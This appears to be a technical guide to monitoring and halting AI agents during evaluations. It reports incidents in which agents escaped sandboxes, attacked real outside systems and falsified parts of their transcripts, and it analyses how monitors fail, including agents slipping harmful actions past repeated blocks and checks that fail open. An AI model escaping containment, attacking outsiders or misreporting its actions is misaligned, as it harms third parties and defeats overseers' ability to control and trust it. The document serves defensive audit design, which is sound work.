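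A check would also have needed an accurate record of what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, making one command appear in place of another. All the cases they saw were small in scale. Still, a monitor that compares the transcript with what the sandbox executed would be harder to mislead than one that reads only the transcript.

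In Irregular's environment, a check could easily have made the same mistake as the model. If the auditor tells the check that the network is simulated, an attack on a real company looks like part of the exercise. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. But those safeguards block hacking in general, so they would presumably have blocked much of the evaluation too. Because the agent was asked to hack, a check for this kind of test has to judge whether the target is in scope.

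**Network rules** would have helped most in Irregular's case, where the fault was simplest. Its environment was meant to be sealed, and a script that tried to open an outside website before the first run would have shown that it wasn't. AISI's agents needed to download tools, so AISI could have allowed only certain addresses. This would have blocked the anonymity network, but GitHub is both a source of tools and the place where the agent approached the maintainer, so the rule would have needed to allow downloads from GitHub and block posts to it.

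OpenAI already had a rule like this, since its agents were supposed to get software only through the internal package service. But the service could reach the internet, and the agents used it to get out of the sandbox. A stricter rule would have limited the service's connections as well as the sandbox's.

### Halts of whole programmes

All three evaluators stopped more than the runs they had caught. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its internal cyber evaluations. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier part of its *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

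Shared faults like these justify a wide halt. Every run in Irregular's environment could have had the same open connection, and every ExploitGym agent could use the same package service.

Deciding when to restart is harder. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows the danger of repairing only the flaw that agents have already used. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the broader steps Anthropic took before resuming its internal cyber evaluations. It added a classifier that checks for sandbox escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts for escapes. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in outside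 the sandbox.

Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow similar practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The evaluator confirms that each task can be solved, since agents with impossible tasks often look for other ways.
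- The prompt states limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may be wrong.
- A monitor that knows the scope of the exercise watches each run and ends it if the agent goes outside that scope.

Anthropic had resumed both internal and outside cyber evaluations by 31 August.

OpenAI set aside the research model that had driven most of the attack, and in August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 27 June, staff had let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Now, for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

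Thirty minutes is still long for a large batch, because 700 agents each taking one action every 10 seconds would start 126,000 actions in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut activity down without waiting for a person.

Both companies took further steps. OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models in September, and Anthropic decided in October to cut live internet access from its internal evaluations.

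### The dispute over realistic tests

Evaluators had reasons for the conditions that made these incidents possible. AISI wants to know the most a model can do, including for a criminal who has removed or evaded its safeguards. That criminal would have internet access, so a test without it could underestimate the danger. A test with a filter on could also underestimate it, because refusals would count as failures. Irregular argues, in a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, that finding such problems only demonstrates the need for rigorous testing.

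The incidents have nevertheless led AISI to require a justification for each evaluation that uses live internet access. AISI had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It is also adding the finer network controls it already used in other evaluations to its cyber ranges, while keeping the ranges as realistic as it can.

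Realism can also make a test less accurate. An agent with internet access can search for the answer or the scoring code, and then its score no longer measures the skill being tested. OpenAI's agents, for example, worked out how to produce the correct answers from public code and spent days trying to make those answers look legitimate.

A closed test also has weaknesses. If the evaluator supplies software through an internal service, the agent gets another program to attack. If the evaluator tells the agent that nothing is real, the agent may treat real systems as part of the test. Anthropic suspects that such instructions contributed to its incidents, although it also blames the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

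Evaluators have a stronger case for switching off safeguards than for switching off monitoring. A filter that refuses to help with hacking changes the score on a hacking test, but a monitor that silently checks for contact with outside systems doesn't, unless it halts a run that has already left the test's scope. Evaluators can therefore remove the filter to measure the model's full ability and keep the monitor to stop the model from reaching real targets.

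A safety audit of a product normally leaves its safeguards on. OpenAI found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks by a factor of more than 100. An audit without these safeguards could greatly overstate how often the deployed product would attack infrastructure, though it might better reflect what happens if someone obtains the model without them.

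### The runs that nobody reported

Published incidents can't show how often halting works. If a check stops an agent before it contacts a real system, there is no victim to notify and usually no public report. Ten published failures could mean that checks stopped none of 10 dangerous runs, or 990 of 1,000.

The number of failures is uncertain too. Anthropic found its six runs only because it searched for them, and AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. Reviews on this scale depend on software to search the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of their analysis, and some of the activity was missing from their data.

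The incidents also can't be combined into a general harm rate, because Anthropic and AISI counted different things. Anthropic found six runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500, when it searched many kinds of evaluation for break-ins to real systems. AISI found 10 out of 122, about one in 12, but it counted any action outside the scope of two difficult challenges in which it had deliberately allowed internet access.

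To judge the controls, auditors would need evaluators to publish, along with their failures, how many runs each check stopped, how many of those stops were justified, and how far the agent had got before each stop.

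## How often the checks are right

No counts of justified halts have been published, so the best evidence on checks comes from tests on runs that people or models have already labelled as harmful or harmless. A check can look much better in these tests than it would in a real batch, mainly because many tests score single steps, while a halt ends a whole run.

### Per step and per run

Three rates describe a check:

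- **Sensitivity** is the share of harmful cases that the check flags. Many papers call it *recall*.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the check flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It depends on how common harm is, so the same check can be precise in one audit and imprecise in another.

A "case" can be a single step or a whole run. If any flag halts the run, the rate per run matters more than the rate per step. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts by run, so a harmless run is a false positive if the check intervenes at any step.

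If a check flags a harmless step with probability *f*, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless run of *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

In the worked example, a false-positive rate of 0.5% per step gives an 18% chance of a false halt over 40 steps. In the table, the check is assumed to catch 90% of the harmful runs.

| | 0.5% per step | 0.05% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false halt in a harmless run | 18% | 2% |
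| False halts in 980 harmless runs | 178 | 19 |
| True halts in 20 harmful runs | 18 | 18 |
| Precision | 9% | 48% |

If a check flags 0.5% of harmless steps, about ten of every eleven halts are false. At a tenth of that rate, about half are still false. To halt no more than 1% of harmless runs, the check could flag only about one harmless step in 4,000.

A false flag can also halt a run before the agent does harm. If the harm would come at step 20, a check with a false-flag rate of 0.5% per step has a 9% chance of halting the run before then. The table leaves this out. A test that counts any flag in a harmful run as a success would overstate the check's sensitivity.

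A single summary score can hide these problems. In the worked example, a check that never flags anything would score 98% on *accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are right. *F1*, another common score, combines precision and sensitivity. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that answering "unsafe" every time on R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records, gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five real models. The score is this high because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. With harm in 2% of runs, the same strategy would score 0.04.

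### Errors that come in clusters

The 18% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which they often aren't. If a scenario has a folder called "passwords" that contains only test data, the check may raise a false flag every time the agent opens it.

If a check's false-positive rate averages 0.5% per step, the chance of falsely halting a 40-step run is between 0.5% and 20%. It is 0.5% if the check flags every step of a few runs and nothing in the others, and 20% if it never flags the same run twice. If false positives are independent across steps, the chance is about 18%, which is close to the worst case.

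False halts can do more damage when they cluster. If 178 false halts fall at random, almost every scenario keeps at least one complete attempt. If they instead fall on all four attempts at the same scenarios, the auditor has no complete attempt for about 45 of the 250 scenarios.

Missed harm can cluster too. A sensitivity of 90% could mean that the check misses every kind of harm occasionally, or that it always misses one kind. In the second case, repeating the scenario won't catch that harm, and a second check can catch it only if it makes different mistakes.

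An auditor can avoid the independence assumption by measuring false positives on whole runs, if the test runs are about as long as those in the batch.

### Measured accuracy on agent runs

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on 108 runs in which a coding agent did something harmful, such as sending out secrets, and 108 harmless runs of the same tasks. Language models wrote the runs from a catalogue of 127 incident patterns, and reviewers with security backgrounds marked the first harmful step. The best of the four main checks was a *model judge*, a general language model (here GPT-4.1-mini) instructed to assess each step. It flagged 95.4% of the harmful runs and 5.6% of the harmless ones.

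Felicia and colleagues calculate a precision of 60% for a collection in which 8.1% of runs are harmful. If 2% were harmful, precision would be 26%. The runs in their dataset average only about 13 steps. At the same rate of false flags per step, 17% of harmless 40-step runs would end in a false halt, and precision with 2% harmful runs would fall further, to about 10%.

The four checks in *SafePred* (2026) judged 79% to 91% of steps correctly in labelled runs from the WASP benchmark, with per-step false-positive rates of 2.5% to 6.2%. If those rates held in the worked example, the checks would halt 64% to 92% of the harmless runs.

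Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check in its coding agent, Claude Code, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. At a 0.4% rate, the chance of at least one false block in 40 calls is about 15%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, whether correct or not.

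A stress test of the same product gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used deliberately ambiguous requests for jobs such as deleting old branches of a code project. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 253 actions, and the check missed 81% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

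Part of the gap comes from Claude Code's rules for approving some actions in advance, such as edits inside the user's project. The published rates imply that 51 of the 142 harmful actions never reached the classifier. But the classifier also missed 70% of those that did. The labels came from another Claude model, with some human verification, and many cases were probably borderline. Sensitivity depends on the cases as well as the check, so an auditor can't assume that a published figure applies to a new set of scenarios.

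| Check | Unit | Harm caught | False positives | False halts over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, Felicia and colleagues | Run of about 13 steps | 95% | 5.6% | 17% |
| Four checks, *SafePred* | Step | Not given | 2.5% to 6.2% | 64% to 92% |
| Claude Code, Anthropic | Action | 83% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Claude Code, Ji and colleagues | Action | 19% | 19.8% | Over 99% |

The last column assumes independent errors and one checked action per step.

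Other studies score whole runs after they finish. *HazardAuditor* (2026), a model trained to recognise unsafe runs, averages about 90% accuracy on three benchmarks. This is weak evidence of how accurately a model would halt 40-step runs in which harm is rare. In R-Judge, one of the three, about half the records are unsafe, and *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that the records average 5.28 turns.

### Catching harm early

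A check that flags harmful runs only at their last step has high sensitivity but prevents very little harm. Felicia and colleagues therefore measure how many of the flagged harmful runs were first flagged at the first harmful step or within the next three steps.

The model judge did this in 89% of the harmful runs it flagged, or about 85% of all harmful runs. A set of 847 text patterns did so in only 23%, about the same as flagging a random step (24%). The patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but on average they fired five steps before anything harmful happened. They also flagged 78% of the harmless runs.

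The judge was slower to flag subtle harm. Its flags were timely in 72% of runs where the agent gave itself extra privileges and 78% of runs where the agent sent out data, though each figure comes from only about 18 runs. A delay of three steps can also be too long if the agent has already sent the data.

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to raise an alarm at the first step that makes a task fail. They made a pair of training examples from each failed run. The right answer was to continue in the example that stopped just before the error, and to raise an alarm in the one that included it.

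The trained model raised false alarms in 2.4% of successful runs and named the correct step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model without this training, raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful runs and named the correct step in 54.0% of failed ones. The errors in the failed runs were wrong answers and faulty code rather than harm, but auditors could build the same kind of training pairs from harmful runs.

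The low false-alarm rate may not carry over to other data, because the test runs came from the same collection as the training runs. Zhang and colleagues also tested the model on an outside collection, where it identified the correct step in 57.7% of cases. That collection contains only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

### Rules, trained classifiers and model judges

| Kind of check | Accuracy | Cost | Delay |
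|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Good for exact conditions, poor for intent | Almost nothing per step | Almost none |
| Trained classifiers | Good on cases like their training data, uncertain elsewhere | Labelled examples, then usually a small model | Depends on the model's size |
| Model judges | Best on varied harm in *StepShield*, but sensitive to their instructions | A model call for each step | Usually seconds |

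Fixed rules work best when the auditor can state exactly what is forbidden, such as contact with any address not on a list. *AI Agent Monitoring Needs Runtime Intervention* reports that Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith found that formal rules about the order of events detected violations better than model judges did. The judges got worse as the relevant events moved further apart.

Model judges can be expensive because a judge that rereads the whole conversation after every step processes about as many tokens as the audited model. Showing the judge only part of the record saves money, but the judge may then miss harm that builds up over several steps.

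Model judges also slow a run down. On single requests, *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) measured median delays of 3.9 to 23.9 seconds for five model judges, against 0.7 seconds for a system called JEV. Over 40 steps, the judges' delays would add between 2.6 and 16 minutes to a run.

A more expensive judge isn't always better. Felicia and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 cost 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini but caught slightly fewer harmful runs (93% against 95%), although its flags were a little better timed. Another model, o4-mini, flagged only 0.9% of harmless runs but caught just 88% of harmful ones.

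Auditors can combine a cheap check with an expensive one, but accuracy depends on how they combine them. Felicia and colleagues also tested a system in which fixed rules decided the cases that seemed clear and a model judge reviewed only the rest. The system flagged 44% of harmless runs because the judge could not correct the rules' mistakes in the cases that seemed clear.

In Anthropic's check, a slower second stage reviews everything the fast first stage flags. Anthropic reports that the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. An auditor could pause the run when the first stage flags an action and halt it only if the second stage confirms the flag.

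All these checks have trouble when a command's text doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. It deletes only those files in one project, but deletes the source code in another where the build script has been changed.

The Caper system saves a snapshot of the sandbox, runs the agent's command, and gives a model judge a short report of what changed. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot. In a test on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems, which included rules, trained classifiers and Claude Code's own check. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of otherwise identical tasks with a harmless tool.

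Wu and colleagues built that benchmark themselves. On SABER, an existing benchmark, the gap was smaller but still large, at 6.7% against 14.8% to 21.2%. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it also cuts off the network. It therefore suits audits with a closed sandbox.

People aren't necessarily a better check. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's check blocked 89% of the same commands. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. An auditor who reviews only flagged steps would see fewer requests, but with a precision of 9%, most of those requests would be false alarms.

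### Verdicts that change and labels that people dispute

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same text. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five judges each assess the same agent runs three times, with identical instructions and the models' randomness setting at zero. Two verdicts on the same run differed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent judge, and 6.8% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini, the least consistent. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini, at 6.3%.

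Changing a judge's instructions can change more of its verdicts than rerunning it with the same instructions. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the front without changing its meaning, one judge changed 9.1% more of its verdicts than it did on identical reruns. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Different judges agreed on 63% to 88% of runs. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous runs, so a typical audit might see fewer changes.

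Two studies suggest that judges are inconsistent mainly in certain cases, though the judges they tested compared the quality of answers, not their safety. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge with its randomness set to zero gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of items, but on the rest about a third of the pairs of verdicts differed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) allowed more randomness and found an average flip rate near 14%, with no flips on many questions and nearly random verdicts on others.

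A judge that rereads the whole record after every step has repeated chances to flag the same harmless action. Suppose the agent does something harmless but ambiguous at step 10, and the judge has a 10% chance of flagging it on each reading. If the judge rereads it after each of the next 30 steps and its verdicts are independent, the action has about a 96% chance of causing a false halt. The auditor can reduce this risk by asking the judge only whether the latest step is harmful, with the earlier steps as context.

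Human labels have limits too. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people independently labelled each of 160 agent runs as safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 80.0% of the runs. A GPT-5.4 judge matched the individual human labels 78.1% of the time, almost as often as the people agreed. On the runs where both people agreed, the judge matched them 85.2% of the time.

If two people disagree about whether a run was harmful, a check can't match both, so some of its measured errors are disputes about what counts as harm. Auditors can reduce these disputes by defining harm in writing for each scenario before anyone labels a run. In the disk-space scenario, for example, they need to decide whether opening the password file is harmful or only using a password is.

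### How likely harm must be to justify a halt

A flag with a precision of 9% can still justify a halt if the harm would be serious enough. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is really doing harm, *F* the cost of a false halt, and *H* the cost of letting harm continue. Halting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and continuing has an expected cost of pH. Halting is therefore cheaper when:

pH > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + H)

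If *H* is 200 times *F*, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. A flag that is right 9% of the time is well above this, so the supervisor should halt even though most halts will be false. At that precision, halting is worthwhile whenever *H* is more than about ten times *F*.

Some checks return a score instead of a yes or no, and auditors shouldn't treat the score as *p* without adjusting for how rare harmful steps are. Suppose that in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless steps, half the steps with a score of 50% were harmful. In the worked example, only one step in 2,000 is harmful, so a step with the same score has about a 0.05% chance of being harmful. To reach the 0.5% threshold, a step would need a score of about 91%.

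In an audit, even a correct halt loses the evidence of what the agent would have done next, which the formula leaves out. If that evidence is worth *M*, the threshold becomes F / (F + H − M). Halting is never worthwhile once *M* exceeds *H*, as it probably does in a sealed sandbox with invented data.

*F* is usually lower in an audit than in a live service, where a false halt interrupts somebody's work. To avoid such interruptions, Anthropic lets Claude Code try another approach after a block, and stops it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. In an audit, nobody is waiting for the agent, so a false halt wastes the money spent on the run so far, perhaps up to $2.00, and leaves one result incomplete.

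False halts matter more as they accumulate, because losing all four attempts at a scenario is much worse than losing one. Reviewing halts also takes staff time. At ten minutes each, the 196 halts in the worked example would take about 33 hours to review.

*H* is harder to state because the auditor may not know what the agent can reach. The damage could range from a deleted test file to a break-in at another company, and most of it may fall on outsiders. The auditor may find it easier to say how many harmless runs they would give up to stop one harmful one. Giving up 200 implies a threshold of about 0.5%, and giving up ten implies about 9%. This number can differ by type of harm, so an audit may need more than one threshold.

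### Testing a check before the batch

Before the batch, an auditor can estimate a check's error rates by running the check on recordings of runs already known to be harmful or harmless. The harmless recordings can come from pilot runs that people have read and judged harmless. To make harmful ones, the auditor can edit a harmful step into a recording or instruct an agent to misbehave in a sealed sandbox.

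The check should read each recording one step at a time, as it would during the batch, without seeing later steps. The auditor notes the first flag and compares it with the first harmful step. A flag before that step is a false positive, even if the run later turns harmful.

The harmless examples need to be hard to tell apart from the harmful ones. Wu and colleagues pair each dangerous task with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. A check that flags both is reacting to what the tasks share rather than to the harm.

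The auditor should also hold back some examples while adjusting the check. Anthropic did this with Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve its check, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic hadn't seen. The improved check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

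Small tests leave wide uncertainty, so the table gives 95% intervals, calculated with the Wilson method for proportions. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere in the interval.

| Test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful runs | 18 flagged (90%) | 70% to 97% |
| 100 harmful runs | 90 flagged (90%) | 83% to 94% |
| 100 harmless runs | 2 flagged (2%) | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 500 harmless runs | 10 flagged (2%) | 1.1% to 3.6% |

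If a check flags 2 of 100 harmless test runs, the worked example could contain anywhere from 5 to 69 false halts. With 18 true halts, precision could be anywhere from 21% to 77%. Testing 500 harmless runs, with the same share flagged, narrows that range to between 34% and 63%. The published studies have similarly uncertain results. Anthropic's 17% miss rate, measured on 52 actions, has a confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

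As a rule of thumb, if a check flags none of *n* harmless runs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 2%, an auditor needs about 150 harmless runs with no flags. Repeating the check on the same recording shows how consistent the check is, but doesn't replace new recordings.

Planted harm may also be easier to spot than real misbehaviour. Anthropic's check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data, but 17% of the real actions that went too far. Auditors should therefore treat sensitivity on planted runs as an optimistic estimate. They should also repeat the test whenever they change the check's model or instructions, because even small wording changes can alter its verdicts.

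## How checks, retries and caps affect one another

A check that does well on recordings can still distort the results of a batch, because the supervisor is also retrying and capping runs. For example, a retry can erase a flag, and a cap can end a run before the check has read the run's last step.

### Rerunning flagged runs

In the worked example, about ten of every eleven halts are false, so an auditor may want to rerun the halted runs and keep the new results. Suppose an agent does harm in 20% of runs of one scenario, and a check flags 90% of the harmful runs and none of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens if the supervisor reruns flagged runs and keeps only the last attempt.

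| Reruns allowed | Flagged | Harmful but not flagged | All harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 2.0% | 20% |
| One | 3.2% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Two | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.0% |

If flagged runs are rerun up to twice, a flag stays in the results only if the check flags all three attempts, so the reported rate falls from 18% to 0.6% (0.18³) even though the model hasn't changed. Even a person who read every remaining transcript would find harm in only 3.0% of them, and the check would have missed about four fifths of those cases. Rerunning crashed runs biases the results less, because crashes are usually less closely linked to harm than flags are.

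An audit can accidentally rerun a run that was halted for harm. When an approver terminates a run, Inspect logs the termination as a limit, so the setting for rerunning errors shouldn't affect that run. But if an auditor's own code raises an ordinary exception when it finds harm, Inspect treats the halt as an error and may rerun the run. The UK AI Security Institute documents a special exception for custom limits that ends the run without an error.

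The remedy is to treat a flag as a result and keep every attempt. This leaves the 178 false halts in the worked example as incomplete runs. Rerunning only the halts that a reviewer has found to be false inflates the harm rate, just as rerunning only the harmless crashes does. At a 2% harm rate, rerunning all 178 would add three or four harmful runs and raise the measured rate to about 2.4%.

It is better to pause a flagged run and continue it if the flag turns out to be false, though this leaves the sandbox idle until someone has reviewed the flag. Auditors who use Inspect's checkpoints for this should not mark the run as invalid first. According to UK AISI, since 16 September 2026 Inspect has discarded an invalidated run's checkpoints and restarted the run from the beginning.

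### Repeated attempts after a block

If the supervisor blocks an action and lets the agent continue, the agent can try again within the same run. Suppose an agent keeps proposing a harmful action, and the check has a 90% chance of catching each proposal, independently of the others. If the supervisor ends the run after three blocks in a row, the agent has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting an action through before the run ends.

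A harmless action between two harmful ones resets a count of consecutive blocks, so OpenAI's Codex has a second limit. It interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. An agent that alternated harmful and harmless requests could still make ten harmful requests, with a 65% chance that at least one would pass.

A limit of three blocks in total would reduce this to 27% and would rarely halt a harmless run. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% per step, about 0.1% of harmless 40-step runs would get three false flags, compared with 18% that would get at least one. The 0.1% figure would be higher if false flags cluster in certain scenarios. Whatever the limit, the auditor should record the first blocked proposal as a result, even if the agent then finds a harmless way to finish.

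### Confirming a flag with a second check

A supervisor can also reduce false halts by sending each flag to a second check and halting only if that check agrees. Suppose the second check confirms 10% of false flags and 95% of true ones. The false-positive rate per step then falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the worked example changes as follows:

| | First check only | With confirmation |
|---|---|---|
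| False halts | 178 | 19 |
| True halts | 18 | 17.1 |
| Precision | 9% | 47% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 85.5% |

The second check costs little because it reads only flagged steps. It makes a little over 200 calls, compared with 40,000 for the first check. The run has to wait for the second check's answer, or the agent could continue a harmful action.

The larger drawback of confirming a flag before halting is missed harm. Confirmation avoids 159 false halts but misses about 0.9 more harmful runs, so it is worthwhile only if letting harm continue is less than about 176 times as bad as a false halt. If it is 200 times as bad, the supervisor should halt at the first flag.

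Asking the same model the same question twice helps less, because whatever misled it the first time is still in the text. When Weng and colleagues had judges assess the same runs repeatedly, even the least consistent judge gave different verdicts only 6.8% of the time. If the second check confirmed 70% of the first check's false flags, the worked example would still have about 128 false halts and a precision of only 12%.

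The second call can help more if its instructions differ from the first's. The two stages of Claude Code's check use the same model and almost the same input, but Anthropic instructs the first to answer immediately and lean towards blocking, and the second to reason carefully. Judging by the published error rates, the second stage confirms only about 5% of the false flags, but about 89% of the true flags on real actions and 96% of those on synthetic attempts to send out data.

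The two stages still miss some of the same problems. Neither reads the results of the agent's tools, so neither would detect passwords in a folder listing. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

A second check is more independent if it uses different evidence, such as the files that changed or the network traffic. In Inspect, a model could check each action first and escalate the flagged ones to a person.

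Confirmation can only remove flags, so to catch more harm, the supervisor could instead halt if either of two checks flags a step. If both checks have 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent, sensitivity rises to 99%. But the supervisor would also halt about 324 of the 980 harmless runs.

### When a check gives no answer

A check may time out, lose its connection or return something the supervisor can't interpret. The supervisor can then *fail closed*, blocking the step, or *fail open*, letting it through.

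If the check fails to return an answer on 5% of steps and failing closed ends the run, about 87% of 40-step runs halt for this reason (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). If the failures are independent, retrying the check once reduces this to about 10%, because both attempts fail on only 0.25% of steps. A second retry reduces it to about 0.5%. Retrying the check is a good use of retries because it doesn't give the agent another attempt.

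Failures often aren't independent, however. If the check's provider is down for ten minutes, an immediate retry fails too, and every parallel run halts at about the same time. The supervisor should instead pause the runs until the check works again. But pauses use up clock time, so a ten-minute pause under a 15-minute clock-time cap would leave only five minutes for work. Auditors therefore need to set the clock-time cap high enough to allow for pauses, and limit the agent's work with a separate cap on working time or steps.

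Failing closed can also mean blocking one action without ending the run. In the example, the supervisor would block about two actions in an average run. If it ended a run only after three blocks in a row, about 0.5% of runs would end this way. But an agent might take a block as a sign that it had done something wrong and change its plan. OpenAI's Codex reduces this risk by reporting timeouts separately from denials, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

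Failing open keeps the runs going, but it lowers sensitivity from 90% to 85.5% if the harm is visible in only one step and the failures are random. The loss is greater if the check fails more often on harmful steps, which may happen when very long tool outputs both contain the harm and cause timeouts. If the check returned no result on half of the harmful steps, sensitivity would be 45%.

In a sealed sandbox, an auditor can fail open, letting the run continue when the check gives no answer, and use the log to check the missing steps afterwards. This restores the measurement but can't prevent harm, so it doesn't suit a scenario that uses a real service. In either case, the log needs a separate entry for "no answer". Recording these steps as flags would make 87% of runs appear harmful, and recording them as cleared would hide which steps to check again.

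Software can also fail open by accident. The UK AI Security Institute reports that until a fix on 9 October 2026, Inspect ran the original action if an approver chose to modify it but didn't supply the new version. Inspect now rejects the action. The institute says Inspect also fails closed if the code that displays an action for approval crashes, rejecting the action and telling the model why.

### Checks that refuse to read harmful material

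A model used as a check may refuse to read a transcript because it contains harmful text, or its provider's filter may block the request. These failures happen mostly on the steps the auditor cares about.

Suppose the check refuses to answer on 40% of harmful steps and 0.1% of harmless ones. If the supervisor fails open, sensitivity falls from 90% to 54%. If it treats a refusal as a flag, sensitivity rises to 94%, and false halts in the worked example rise from 178 to about 210. Under these assumptions, a refusal is stronger evidence of harm than an ordinary flag, because about 17% of refusals would be on harmful steps, compared with about 5% of flags.

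That approach fails when every transcript contains alarming text, as in a hacking test, because the check might refuse in almost every run. The auditor would need a different model, or the provider's permission to use the same model with weaker filters. Sending refused steps to a person also works but takes staff time.

The supervisor first has to recognise the refusal. According to UK AISI, until 1 October 2026 an Inspect run failed if OpenAI declined a request because of biological risk. Inspect now treats this response as a content filter stop, so the caller receives a reply instead of an error. A supervisor that only checks the reply for the word "harmful" might find nothing and let the step through, so it should require an explicit "no flag" before clearing a step.

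### Checks that share the run's budget

Checks use tokens, money and time, so a cap can limit the check as well as the agent. Suppose a run is capped at 820,000 tokens, enough for 40 steps if the conversation grows by 1,000 tokens per step. A check that rereads the whole conversation after each step doubles token use, so the run ends after step 28. If harm is equally likely at every step, the audit misses 30% of it, and a 2% harm rate appears as 1.4%.

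The opposite problem occurs if the check has its own small budget and the supervisor fails open when that budget runs out. If the check stops after step 28, the agent continues for 12 more steps without supervision, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 63%. Sensitivity falls most in long runs, which also give the agent the most time to do harm.

A check can also stop working because the conversation is too long for the model running it. Since 31 October 2026, Inspect's Sentinel component has given monitors a token count and their model's input budget. A monitor could use these to shorten the conversation record before the check fails.

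Inspect avoids most of this by not counting its own checks towards the run's caps. Auditors who add a monitor to the agent's own code can exempt it too, using the UK AI Security Institute's `suspend_limits()` function. The clock-time cap still applies, so if each step takes 10 seconds and the check adds 25, a 15-minute cap ends the run after 25 steps.

Separate budgets for the agent and the check don't prevent rejected calls if both use the same provider account and exceed its rate limit. Suppose the account allows 300 calls per minute, and 50 parallel runs each take a step every 10 seconds. The agents make 300 calls per minute and the checks need another 300, so the provider rejects half of all calls. Many checks therefore give no answer when the most agents are active. The auditor can use a second account, if the provider gives it a separate limit, or run 25 agents at a time, which makes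 the batch take about twice as long.

### Ways to spend less on checks

An auditor who can't afford to check every step separately has several options:

| Method | Check calls in the worked example | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Check every step with a separate budget | 40,000 | Nothing, but it could double the cost of the batch |
| Check a random half of the steps | 20,000 | Half of the harm visible in only one step |
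| Check after every fifth step, reading all five | 8,000 | Up to four steps of warning |
| Check only actions that leave the sandbox | About 3,200 at Codex's rate | Harm inside the sandbox |
| Use cheaper rules once the budget runs out | Fixed in advance | Accuracy later in the run or batch |

Random sampling is usually the worst of these for harm that happens in a single step, because it cuts sensitivity from 90% to 45%. Reading five steps together needs fewer calls and still covers every step. But it can't prevent the harmful action, so it suits sealed sandboxes better than real services.

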